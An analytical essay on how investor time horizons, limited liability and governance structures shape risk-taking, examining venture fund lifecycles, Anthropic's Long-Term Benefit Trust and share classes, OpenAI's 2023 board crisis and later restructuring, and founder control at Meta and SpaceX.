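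Established venture firms partly avoid the deadline by running several funds at once and putting young startups into the newest. Barrot still found that when funds in general were nearer their end, startups were older when they first received venture money. Long projects suffer most. Barrot cites a 2011 survey in which nearly 40% of venture firms had moved money away from companies developing treatments for serious diseases because American drug approval took so long.

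Startups also do worse when they join a fund late in its life. In *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues (2025) studied 1,043 first investments in very young Israeli startups. On average, 23.5% of the startups were later sold or listed, and the chance was up to 5 percentage points lower for each extra year of the fund's age. Older funds provided fewer follow-on rounds and were less likely to take a board seat. Experienced founders also tended to choose younger funds, so the gap partly reflects which founders each fund attracted.

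Bhattacharya and Ince (2012), in *Last Exit Before Toll*, found that companies went public or found buyers sooner when the funds backing them were close to the end of their term. Lenders also charge startups more for loans that fall due when their backers' fund is old, according to *Venture Debt*, a study of loans between 2005 and 2024.

### After a listing

Going public replaces one set of short-term pressures with another. Its effect on innovation is hard to measure because companies may list just after a breakthrough, in which case their next inventions would probably have been less impressive anyway. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that filed to go public and went ahead with companies that filed and then withdrew. The filings date from 1985 to 2003 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2013).

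Companies that withdraw may still be weaker than those that go ahead, so Bernstein used movements in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. If two similar software companies file in the same year, one just before the index falls sharply and the other just before it rises, the first is more likely to withdraw, for reasons unrelated to its research. Bernstein compared companies on this basis over the following five years. As a check, he looked at two-month movements in the index at other times, when they could no longer affect the decision to list, and found no effect on later innovation.

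Going public reduced citations to a company's patents by about 40%, while the number of patents did not change. Listed companies seem to have moved towards more conventional research. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Acquired patents made up almost a third of their total in the five years after going public, and were better than their own.

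The result applies to companies that might withdraw a planned listing if the market fell, not to those that would list regardless. Bernstein (2012) also warns in *IPOs and Innovation* that it does not prove listing harms innovation overall, because the prospect of going public may encourage people to start companies.

These findings have unclear implications for distant risks, because citations measure novelty and a novel product can be more dangerous than a conventional one. A company that becomes more cautious about research after listing may invent less but also create fewer new hazards. None of the studies measured harm to customers, neighbours or anyone else outside the company.

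### Capped loss

Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm their company does. Bank shareholders were in the same position before the 2008 crisis.

Suppose investors have a $100 million stake in a startup with a new product. If the startup releases it now, there is a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and costs outsiders $50 billion. Two years of testing would remove the danger but cost the investors $50 million, because competitors would catch up.

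| | Release now | Test for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' expected loss from an accident | $1 million | $0 |
| Investors' cost of delay | $0 | $50 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss from an accident | $500 million | $0 |

The investors do better by releasing now, even though testing would prevent ten times as much expected harm as it costs. They would prefer to test only if the chance of an accident were above 50%. If they had to bear the whole loss, they would prefer to test whenever that chance was above about 0.1%.

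A longer fund life would not change this, because even an investor who never had to sell would lose at most $100 million. A patient investor might mind the delay less, but testing would still have to cost less than $1 million to be the better choice. Time horizons matter little here because the accident could happen next month. In the simple model of tenure, even an investor who gives the accident its full weight faces an expected loss of only $1 million.

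Concern for their reputation gives the fund's managers some reason to be careful, but not enough. If they would also lose their next fund and $200 million in fees after an accident, their expected loss would rise by $2 million. Venture investors are also used to losing whole stakes, since they write off most of their investments. When a fund is doing badly, the managers' share of profits makes them even less cautious, because further losses can't reduce a share that is already worth nothing. Managers with profits to protect have more reason for caution, and the published version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* finds that those whose funds had done well early chose less innovative companies.

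Founders may decide differently from their investors. They often have most of their wealth and reputation tied to one company, and some would accept a large loss to avoid hurting people. But a founder who wants to spend two years on testing usually needs another funding round, and investors can refuse to provide it.

### Liability, insurance and longer-lived funds

Making companies pay for the harm they cause works well when they can afford to pay. In the example, it changes nothing because the investors have already counted their whole stake as lost. If the company were worth $400 million, it would go bankrupt after paying its victims less than 1% of their losses. Lawmakers could make shareholders pay the rest, but many pension funds would then stop buying shares in startups, including harmless ones.

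Compulsory insurance avoids this problem by making the company pay for the risk in advance. Suppose the startup must buy insurance before release, and the insurer charges only what it expects to pay out, which is 1% of the cover if the startup hasn't tested the system and nothing if it has. With $1 billion of cover, releasing without testing costs the investors $10 million for the insurance and $1 million in expected losses, so they still do it. With $5 billion of cover, a tenth of the possible harm, the total rises to $51 million and testing becomes the cheaper choice.

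That depends on the insurer knowing the chance of an accident. If it estimated the chance at 0.1%, the $5 billion policy would cost $5 million and the startup would go ahead with the release. Insurers set prices from records of past accidents, and a new technology has none. They may also refuse to cover a loss large enough to ruin them, in which case compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. American law requires owners of nuclear reactors to buy insurance and to share the cost of a large accident at any of them, but it also caps the industry's total liability, leaving the public with the risk above that cap.

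Changing directors' legal duties can also affect investors who are short of time. Venture investors usually have first claim on the money when a company is sold. Suppose they put in $30 million for 40% of a startup, and a buyer offers $35 million. They would get $30 million, and the founders and employees would get $5 million. If waiting gives an even chance of a $100 million sale or nothing, the investors' expected share is $20 million and the founders and employees' is $30 million. The investors would want to sell, although waiting is worth more overall. *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups* finds that after a court ruling told directors to put ordinary shareholders first, funds nearing their end forced fewer such sales, but venture firms found it harder to raise money. The ruling protected founders and employees, who own ordinary shares, but not outsiders.

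Longer-lived funds would help startups whose products take more than ten years to develop, such as new medicines. Guo, Lou and Pérez-Castrillo find that startups backed by corporate venture funds stay private for longer and receive larger investments. Evergreen funds, which have no end date, are spreading too. In November 2026 the American investment firm Adams Street launched one in Luxembourg for wealthy individuals (Didymus, 2026, *Adams Street expands evergreen platform into VC with Luxembourg fund launch*). The firm's evergreen funds are "semi-liquid", which generally means that investors can ask for some of their money back at set times. Managers of such funds may have to sell investments quickly if many investors withdraw at once. Investors' losses are still capped in both kinds of fund.

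### The case for leaving startups alone

Defenders of venture capital argue that all these remedies would slow the companies that do the most for the future. Barrot notes that few companies receive venture money, yet venture-backed companies account for a majority of American listings. Bernstein's evidence also supports their case, since listed companies bought some of their best patents from outside, mostly by taking over private firms. A rule that discouraged startups could therefore leave large companies with fewer new ideas to buy.

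This argument can change the answer in the worked example. Suppose the new product is a medicine that would be worth $300 million a year to patients beyond what they pay for it. Two years of testing would then cost patients $600 million, more than the $500 million of expected harm it prevents, so releasing now would be better for society. If the benefit were $100 million a year, testing would cost patients $200 million and investors $50 million, and would be worth it because the total is less than the harm prevented.

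The investors would release in both cases, because they neither receive the patients' benefit nor bear the victims' loss. The value of startups in general is therefore a poor reason to trust their judgement about a particular release, but a better reason to aim the remedies narrowly. A startup that makes accounting software could never cause $50 billion of harm, and an insurance requirement that applied only above some level of possible damage would cost it nothing.

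## Anthropic and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised its money from venture investors and large technology companies, but a majority of its directors are elected by a small body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares. In the startup example, investors would release a dangerous product because almost all the harm would fall on outsiders. The trust is an attempt to give people without that motive a say in such decisions. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. It changed its voting rights for the listing, keeping the trust but giving its founders more power.

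### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it began its argument with the harm companies can cause to outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and can't charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to protect the public less well as those risks grew, and it thought AI might create larger risks than any earlier technology.

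Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before listing, gives its public purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' returns and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so a director who lawfully puts the public first may still lose their seat.

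In the startup example, directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully choose to test the product, but investors who elected the whole board could then replace them. If a trust with no shares elects most of the board, investors can no longer replace a majority of the directors for choosing to test. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. It wanted the trust to ensure, for example, that the company's leaders had reasons to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

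Slow vesting and family ownership are meant to make decision-makers more patient. Anthropic's trust depends much more on who the trustees are. They have a legal duty to Anthropic's public purpose and no financial stake in the company, but they are not guaranteed long tenures.

### Who votes for what

Anthropic now has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

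| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
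| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders' share alone decides that vote. Public investors can elect a director only if the founders agree with them or can't agree among themselves. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the co-founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A holders.

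The seven founders are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic also calls Ben Mann a co-founder but left him out of the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

The founders' share has no expiry date. It lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. This rule could keep the founders in control for decades, far longer than under the sunset clauses that investors' groups have asked for.

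Once the share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, points out that companies once used this arrangement to stop hostile takeovers. Someone who bought most of the shares would have to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board. This adds little while the trust exists, because shareholders elect only three directors. It would matter if the trust also lost its power. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

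### Who the trustees have been

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. They decide by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and they serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one of these. The advance notice gives the company a chance to object to new trustees, but not a veto.

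Nine people have served. The table counts the months to early December 2026.

| Trustee | Main post when appointed | Joined | Left | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | 39 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | January 2026 | 28 |
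| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | 7 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 | 3 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 18 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Mid-2026 | Still serving | 5 |
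| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | 2 |

The five trustees who have left stayed for 15 months on average, compared with 21 months for the American nuclear cleanup chiefs, whose turnover many people blamed for broken commitments. But this average makes the trust look less stable than it is because it leaves out the trustees still serving, including Shah, who has served longest. Together the nine have served 137 months, during which five left, or one departure for every 27 months of service. At that rate, a new trustee could expect to stay a little over two years and would have about an 11% chance of lasting five years. Five departures are too few for a precise estimate, and Bernanke's figure could be a month out because Fortune has dated his arrival to both June and July.

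The trust also had all five trustees only for about its first three months, and it had just three between April 2024 and June 2025. If the trustees choose directors by majority vote, as they choose successors, two people could then have filled every seat the trust controlled.

### What one-year terms mean for independence

A one-year term gives a trustee little formal security. A trustee who annoyed the other four could lose the seat within twelve months without being dismissed, whereas a Federal Reserve governor has a term of up to fourteen years. But only fellow trustees, who also hold no shares, decide on renewal. Trustees are therefore better protected from Anthropic's executives and investors, who cannot simply decline to renew a troublesome trustee.

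The Trust also resembles Denmark's industrial foundations in that outsiders cannot vote out its trustees. A weak group of trustees could therefore keep choosing successors like themselves.

Trustees' other careers may affect their independence more than the length of their terms does. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the American government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment on 21 January, as Bahl and Robinson finished their terms. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August.

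Cuéllar went from a body that checks the company to the company's management in seven months. No evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But his successors now know that such a move is possible. A trustee who wants an executive post, and the shares that usually come with it, has a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who could offer it. The rule against holding shares covers a trustee's present interests but can't cover the hope of a future job. The same problem arises when officials later work for companies they regulated.

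A more ordinary problem with short terms is that trustees, like the leaders of the American cleanup office, may leave soon after learning the job. They also have to judge a fast-moving technology from outside, mostly while running other organisations. But a one-year commitment may attract people who would never accept ten years, and a trustee whose knowledge goes out of date is easy to replace.

### What the trust has done so far

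The trust's clearest actions are its choices of directors. It appointed Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. It also elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The company's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the trust, but in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) infers the trust's role from the number of seats.

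According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. Kreps stepped down in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. All four of its seats were therefore filled for at most seven weeks, from mid-April until sometime in May. After that, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director without a conflict of interest. For most of 2026, the majority that the trust's supporters describe existed only on paper, though the trust could have secured it by filling the vacancy. Zinner also reports that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trust may not be entirely free to choose its majority even when it acts promptly.

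At the time of the October filing, two of these directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the lead independent director. The trust's appointees therefore held the posts closest to its purpose. But they come from business and government, and another body might also have picked them.

The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Private advice is difficult to assess, which is also why nobody can trace particular laws to Israel's commissioner for future generations. If the trustees persuaded executives to delay a model, outsiders might see only a later release date.

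The trust's powers beyond electing directors are narrower than some reports suggest. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The charter that loops examined in October gives the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, and the trust could then act through its directors. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the October filing also denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The trust can probably stop a decision only if its directors are in the majority and agree with the trust.

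### Who can overrule or end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and its designers did not want to make it permanent at the first attempt. Anthropic included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained more seats. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, gives two reasons for the increase. Experience would reduce the need for changes, and more powerful technology would make a firm commitment more important.

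Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold before November 2025 at 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred shares. A second route required majorities of the founders and of the preferred stockholders. The entry is an automated summary, so the figure calls for some caution.

By October 2026 the company's charter contained no such override. Loops found that the charter let the trust's share become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several other share classes agreed. Loops concluded that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public.

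The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can do so together. The employees would vote through their Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, had described these shares as carrying tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Accounts of the filing mostly name the two groups without giving the percentage of employee votes required, which would be set in the charter and the trust agreement.

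Outside investors have meanwhile lost most of their influence over the question. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%, before the underwriters took up their extra shares, but all of that stock is Class N, which has no general vote. Shareholders other than the founders together hold 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't form a majority without the founders.

### Critics and replies

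In 2024 the main worry was that investors would end the trust when it became inconvenient. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argued that outsiders could not rule this out, because Anthropic had not published the share of investor votes required. A 90% threshold might be almost impossible to meet, but a 60% threshold might need only a few large investors, who would have the most to gain from an unsafe but profitable release. Stein-Perlman argued that restraining people with enormous financial incentives is hard, and that a badly drafted agreement could fail to do it even if everyone meant well, but did not accuse Anthropic of sabotaging its own trust.

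Stein-Perlman also noted that the trust agreement lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust. A purpose trust has a goal instead of named beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue the trustees if they neglect that goal. The published description gives this right to parties with a financial interest in the company and does not mention the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit.

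Anthropic replies that designers rarely get such a structure right the first time. A trust that nobody could change might leave incompetent or eccentric trustees in control of a company whose products could do great harm. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, Anthropic's model is better than OpenAI's but has not resolved the tension between mission and profit. The paper cites the investors' power to end the trust.

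The listing resolves Stein-Perlman's worry about investors but raises a similar one about insiders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, and employees hold shares too. The trust exists for cases where a decision would enrich the company but endanger outsiders. In those cases, the people able to overrule the trustees would be among those who stood to gain.

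The case for trusting the founders and staff anyway is that they know the technology better than any outsider, and many of them may have joined because they worried about its dangers. The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The rule also requires both groups to agree, so a founder who wanted to abolish the trust would have to persuade the staff. This would protect the public fairly well against one reckless founder, but much less well against an optimistic view that most of the company shared.

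Mowshowitz also criticizes the trustees' expertise. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as they hold their special share, and the trust to take over when enough of them leave. But he thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports his view. In 2023 the trustees included Christiano, one of the best-known researchers on keeping AI systems under control, while the four now serving are a global health executive, a national security expert, an economist and a physicist. The filing still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise.

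One possible reply is that trustees choose directors and don't inspect models, so judgement and independence matter more than technical skill. They could take technical advice from staff or from the outside evaluators Anthropic has let into the company. That works only if trustees can tell when executives or advisers are understating a danger, which could be difficult if they depend on Anthropic for their facts. DuPont's executives, for example, controlled most of the information about its pollution.

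### Which documents are public

The company's charter, registration statement and final prospectus are public. The prospectus discloses the length of trustees' terms and how they choose successors, which the company's 2023 announcement covered only briefly. The announcement and the lawyers' article on the Harvard forum remain the main explanations of why the trust took this form.

In October 2026 the trust agreement was still private, as were an investors' rights agreement and a voting agreement. The trust is apparently a party to the voting agreement, which loops suggests might bind it to choose directors in certain ways. Loops thought the company might publish some of these documents as part of the listing. Until outsiders can read the trust agreement, any account of what the trustees can do rests partly on descriptions by the company and its lawyers.

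### When staff and founders can sell

Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026). An employee with 10,000 shares could have sold 1,000 for about $83,000. Existing shareholders also sold about $2 billion of stock in the offering, while Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale to business partners.

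Companies that go public usually bar founders and staff from selling their remaining shares for a period, often 180 days. If Anthropic's founders face a 180-day restriction, they could begin selling in mid-May 2027.

Sale dates matter because American chief executives have tended to cut investment slightly in the quarters when their own shares vested. Anthropic's employees now have similar dates, and Class E gives them a vote on some of the company's protections. A proposal to weaken the trust might attract more support shortly before a date when thousands of people planned to sell.

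Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Together they own a little under 10% of the company, so they would keep just under 2% of the shares but still hold 50.1% of the general vote through Class F. Like other founders with extra votes, they would then bear very little of the financial cost of a bad decision.

A smaller stake could be an advantage when the risk is harm to people outside the company. If delaying a model for safety reasons lowered the share price by a quarter, a founder who meant to keep all 240 million shares would lose about $5 billion, while one who had given away 80% of them would lose about $1 billion. But a founder who has not yet given the shares away may also count the $4 billion that the chosen causes would lose, and may care deeply about those causes. The pledge therefore reduces the founders' interest in their own wealth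 more reliably than their interest in the share price.

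## OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX

No public dispute has yet tested Anthropic's trust. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a public dispute in November 2023, when the directors of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to take him back.

On paper, few boards have been as independent of investors as OpenAI's. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat and no power to remove a director. Three of the four directors who voted to remove Altman (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist.

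On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit the same day, as did three researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Talks about Altman's return failed, and on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and offered jobs to their colleagues. On Monday staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and resigned. Nearly all of the 770 or so employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted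 against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

### What defeated the board

Money is the most obvious explanation for the letter, though the evidence is incomplete. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy staff holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Staff could not sell on a stock exchange, so this was a rare chance to cash out. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Nobody has shown how many of the people who signed the letter planned to sell, and the reasons they gave in it were about the board's competence and judgement.

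There is also evidence of loyalty. Brockman, Pachocki and their colleagues resigned two days before Microsoft offered anyone a job, when leaving could only have put their payouts at risk. Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief, worked to bring Altman back. But the loyalty was less solid than it looked, as Sutskever testified in 2025 that Murati had supplied much of the material for the memo criticising Altman that he sent to the directors. The number of signatures is also weak evidence of loyalty, because signing became safer with each colleague who signed, and Microsoft had promised to match everyone's pay.

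The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave staff no example of what Altman had concealed, and even Shear threatened to resign unless they produced evidence, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond. It also concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Toner has since said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it. She also said that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

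The directors probably had no allies mainly because they handled Altman's firing badly. Money and loyalty both pushed staff towards Altman, and we can't tell from the record how much each mattered. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. Nobody had the legal power to remove the directors, but if the staff had left, the directors would have been in charge of a company without employees, much as a Yucca Mountain project director with secure tenure would have had no money to spend.

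The law professor Jesse Fried argues that the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman backfired, because Altman stayed while safety-minded directors and researchers left. As Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried and Idan Reiter compare it with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, but the next year the parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. In both cases the directors had the formal right to decide but could not make their decision last, though two cases don't prove that such boards always lose.

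### The Foundation's powers

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable projects. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for changes. In the restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation then held 26%, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former staff and other investors held the rest.

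The Foundation controls Group through a separate class of shares, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and lets it replace them at any time. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan. If votes matched the stakes in October 2025 and the Foundation opposed a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. That fraction would fall if new share sales diluted the Foundation's stake.

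Both attorneys general attached conditions about safety. On safety and security questions, Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' returns, which Anthropic's directors must weigh. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on Group's board but may attend its meetings and receives everything its directors do.

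OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires the Foundation to give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The company must also report publicly every year on progress towards its mission. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

Not For Private Gain considers this much better than the original plan, but points out that a key document on the committee's powers, dated September 2024, is not public. It also doubts that part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal of the chief executive was arguably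 one attempt to do so, and staff can still leave if they dislike the next attempt. However, the committee can delay a model instead, which staff might accept more readily than losing their chief executive.

### Nine people on both boards

Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's summary of its conditions sets a term for Group's directors, so they have no guaranteed period in office and the Foundation's board can replace them at any time.

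The two boards, however, consist mostly of the same people. In June 2026 all eight of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on Group's board. In July David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, would join its board and the safety committee, but would be only a non-voting observer at Group. If nobody has left or moved since, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors make up Group's entire board. A Foundation vote to replace a Group director would then depend on people judging their colleagues or themselves.

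OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid fragmented governance, and directors who sit on both are less likely to learn of a product launch from social media. But they owe duties to shareholders in one role and to the public in the other. The attorneys general required yearly training on the difference between these duties, which may help directors notice a conflict without making it easier to resolve.

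Delaware required at least two Foundation directors to be off Group's board within a year, and Kolter and Christiano both are. California's wording is stricter because it requires someone besides Kolter who was already a director in October 2025 to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined later, so on a literal reading OpenAI meets that condition only if a longer-serving director has also given up a Group seat.

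In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. Christiano thinks such a loss of control could happen very soon. If so, the directors' terms matter less than whether the committee uses its powers in the next year or two.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to look much further ahead. It holds a warrant, a right to extra shares, that pays out if Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. Few owners stand to gain so much from a share price in 2040, but the warrant rewards a higher price rather than safety. Not For Private Gain warns that it could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

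### Preparing to list

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion (Fortune, 2026). In September, Altman said the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It has also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). By early December it had raised about $11 billion (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*).

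A company that needs money has a reason to offer investors more control. Fried told Gioino that if the Foundation's powers made it hard to go public at a good price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Both attorneys general are elected to four-year terms, so the officials who answer that request may not be the ones who negotiated the agreement's conditions.

### Staff shares without a minimum stay

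Since 2025 OpenAI has made it cheaper for new staff to leave. Recruits previously had to stay 12 months before any of their shares vested. OpenAI cut this to six months in April 2025 and abolished the minimum that December, the Wall Street Journal reported. xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, had made a similar change a few months earlier.

If a grant vests at $100,000 a month for four years, someone who leaves after five months now keeps $500,000, whereas they would have received nothing under either of the old rules. The change makes no difference after the first year, because shares already vested gradually from then on.

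The new rule should therefore raise turnover mainly among recent recruits. Offers from rival companies would raise turnover anyway, so an increase in departures would not by itself show that the rule had caused it. OpenAI said the rule was meant to let new people take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. Laux's model of chief executives describes the same problem.

The change has mixed effects on safety. A new researcher who objects to a release can resign without losing all their equity, but a safety team that keeps losing people after a few months will struggle to finish long projects. Even vested equity was not always secure. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

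OpenAI staff have also had more chances to sell their shares. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion worth. Employees who have already sold shares can leave more easily, so another threat to quit en masse would be more credible, whether staff wanted to keep a chief executive or stop a dangerous release.

### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Directors of Meta or SpaceX could not expect to keep their seats if they tried to remove their chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's shareholders elect directors every year, so he can replace any who oppose him. SpaceX has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026. Before that merger, Elon Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of the votes, according to filings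 with the American telecoms regulator.

| | OpenAI | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation | Zuckerberg | Musk |
| Controller's share of the stock | 26% (October 2025) | About 13% | About 42% (before the xAI merger) |
| Controller's fixed term | None | None | None |
| Could the board remove an unwilling chief executive for good? | Yes, if staff and the Foundation accept it | No | No |

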